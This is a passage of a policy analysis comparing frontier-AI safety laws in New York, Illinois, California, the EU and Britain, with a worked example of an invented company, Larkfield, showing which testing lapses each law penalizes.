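New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

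The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had penalties ten times as high and banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. In 2024, Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which had a similar ban.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 is the only one of the three that requires an independent audit. Annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

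Cooley (2026), another law firm, says Illinois may be starting a shift from disclosure to outside verification. As Wilson Sonsini describes the audit, though, it checks whether the company complies with the law's framework requirements. The auditor needn't test the model. If the framework sets an easy test, a company can pass its audit even if no outsider has tried to make the model do something dangerous.

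Companies could also satisfy the Illinois law by meeting federal requirements that the state designates as equivalent or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The White House Accord would be a poor candidate for designation because its clause on outside auditors is vague.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws set a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in these states and everywhere else. This seems right for published frameworks, since a company has little reason to write a separate one for other states.

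#### The attempt to block state laws

Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 aimed to reduce this kind of state regulation. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a federal law that would override many state rules.

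A president can't repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law, and Congress hadn't passed a general AI law when Trump signed the order. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. The order has not stopped states from legislating, although a successful lawsuit still could.

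### Britain's promised bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding in 2025.

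The bill did not appear in 2025. British newspapers attributed the delay partly to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration, and ministers later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

Britain still has no law that makes the agreements binding, and Kyle's plan left open what such a law would require. Turning the published memoranda into law as they stand would achieve very little, because they guarantee so little access. A useful bill would have to specify which models companies must provide and how long before release.

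### Larkfield under each law

Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, released its model in March 2027 after its own staff and an outside firm tested it, but gave no government access to the model. In this example, it has signed the EU's code, sells its model in Europe and the United States, and has an annual turnover of $20 billion. The table also covers a more reckless version of the company that promised tests in its framework but ran none.

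| Law | Skips only the government test | Runs no tests at all | Maximum penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lawful, unless it refused a Commission request for access | Breach of Article 55 | $600 million, and loss of the EU market |
| SB 53 | Lawful, unless its framework promised a government test | Breach of its framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Lawful, unless its framework promised a government test | Breach of its framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
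| SB 315 | Lawful | Lawful until the framework duty starts in 2028 | From 2028, $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty to test in either bill | No duty to test in either bill | None for skipping a test |
| Executive Order 14110 | No longer in force | No longer in force | None |
| British law | Lawful | No breach of any law on AI testing | None |

No law in the table therefore penalizes what Larkfield did. Under state law, the company would have been safest leaving government testing out of its framework. A competitor that promised a government test and then skipped it could owe $1 million in California, even if both companies had tested their models equally well.

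The reckless version carries real penalties, but the American ones are small. In the earlier example, a rival's launch raised the cost of waiting to $70 million, compared with $55 million in benefits and expected losses from exposure. A Californian penalty of $1 million with a 50% chance of exposure adds only $0.5 million to the $55 million. With the EU's maximum fine of $600 million, any chance of a fine above 2.5% would make testing the cheaper choice. The Commission may set a fine far below the maximum, though, and a company might worry more about the publicity of a Californian case than about the money.

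### Voluntary agreements or legal duties

In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak argued for waiting to legislate, asking how governments could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Trump's Executive Order 14365 opposes regulation more strongly, stating that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

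Voluntary agreements have been faster than laws. CAISI tested a new Claude model within two months of signing its first agreements in August 2024. The AI Act entered into force that same August, but the Commission couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models for another two years. But a law doesn't have to take that long. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, partly because it left companies to write most of the details.

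That approach also answers much of Sunak's objection. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 lists the tests a company must run, so methods can change without a new vote in a legislature. But the approach also lets companies lower their own standards. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law requires a company to publish and explain any material change to its framework, but doesn't stop the company from making it.

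Supporters of voluntary testing also argue that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. The best evidence is UK AISI's access to Mythos in April 2026. The EU had a law but didn't get early access, though the Commission's powers hadn't yet started. Virkkunen's complaint about learning of incidents from the press also suggests that a legal duty to report doesn't produce full openness, though she also explained that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

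The fear of leaks is a weaker objection, because the AI Act protects trade secrets that companies hand over, and outside experts working for the Commission must have secure systems. A company may still prefer to show a weakness to testers who can't fine it, which could be a good reason to separate the people who test models from those who impose penalties.

One argument for a legal duty is that it makes competition fairer. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 because it would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". A law applies even to companies that have avoided voluntary agreements. Meta has no known access agreement with CAISI and hasn't signed the EU's code, but it still has to follow SB 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55. Companies still don't all face the same requirements, because smaller developers are exempt from the main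 state duties and each large developer writes its own framework.

Others want regulators to use the powers they already have. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. This is even more true of the American states, which have no power to examine a model and so rely on documents, auditors and whistleblowers.

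A law is also harder for a new government to undo. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting duty on his first day in office, and his administration later renegotiated CAISI's agreements. He has opposed the state laws, but Executive Order 14365 left them all in force. Legislatures can still weaken their own laws, as the EU did in 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. That change left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place, and it had to be voted on in public, whereas CAISI and the companies rewrote their agreements in private.
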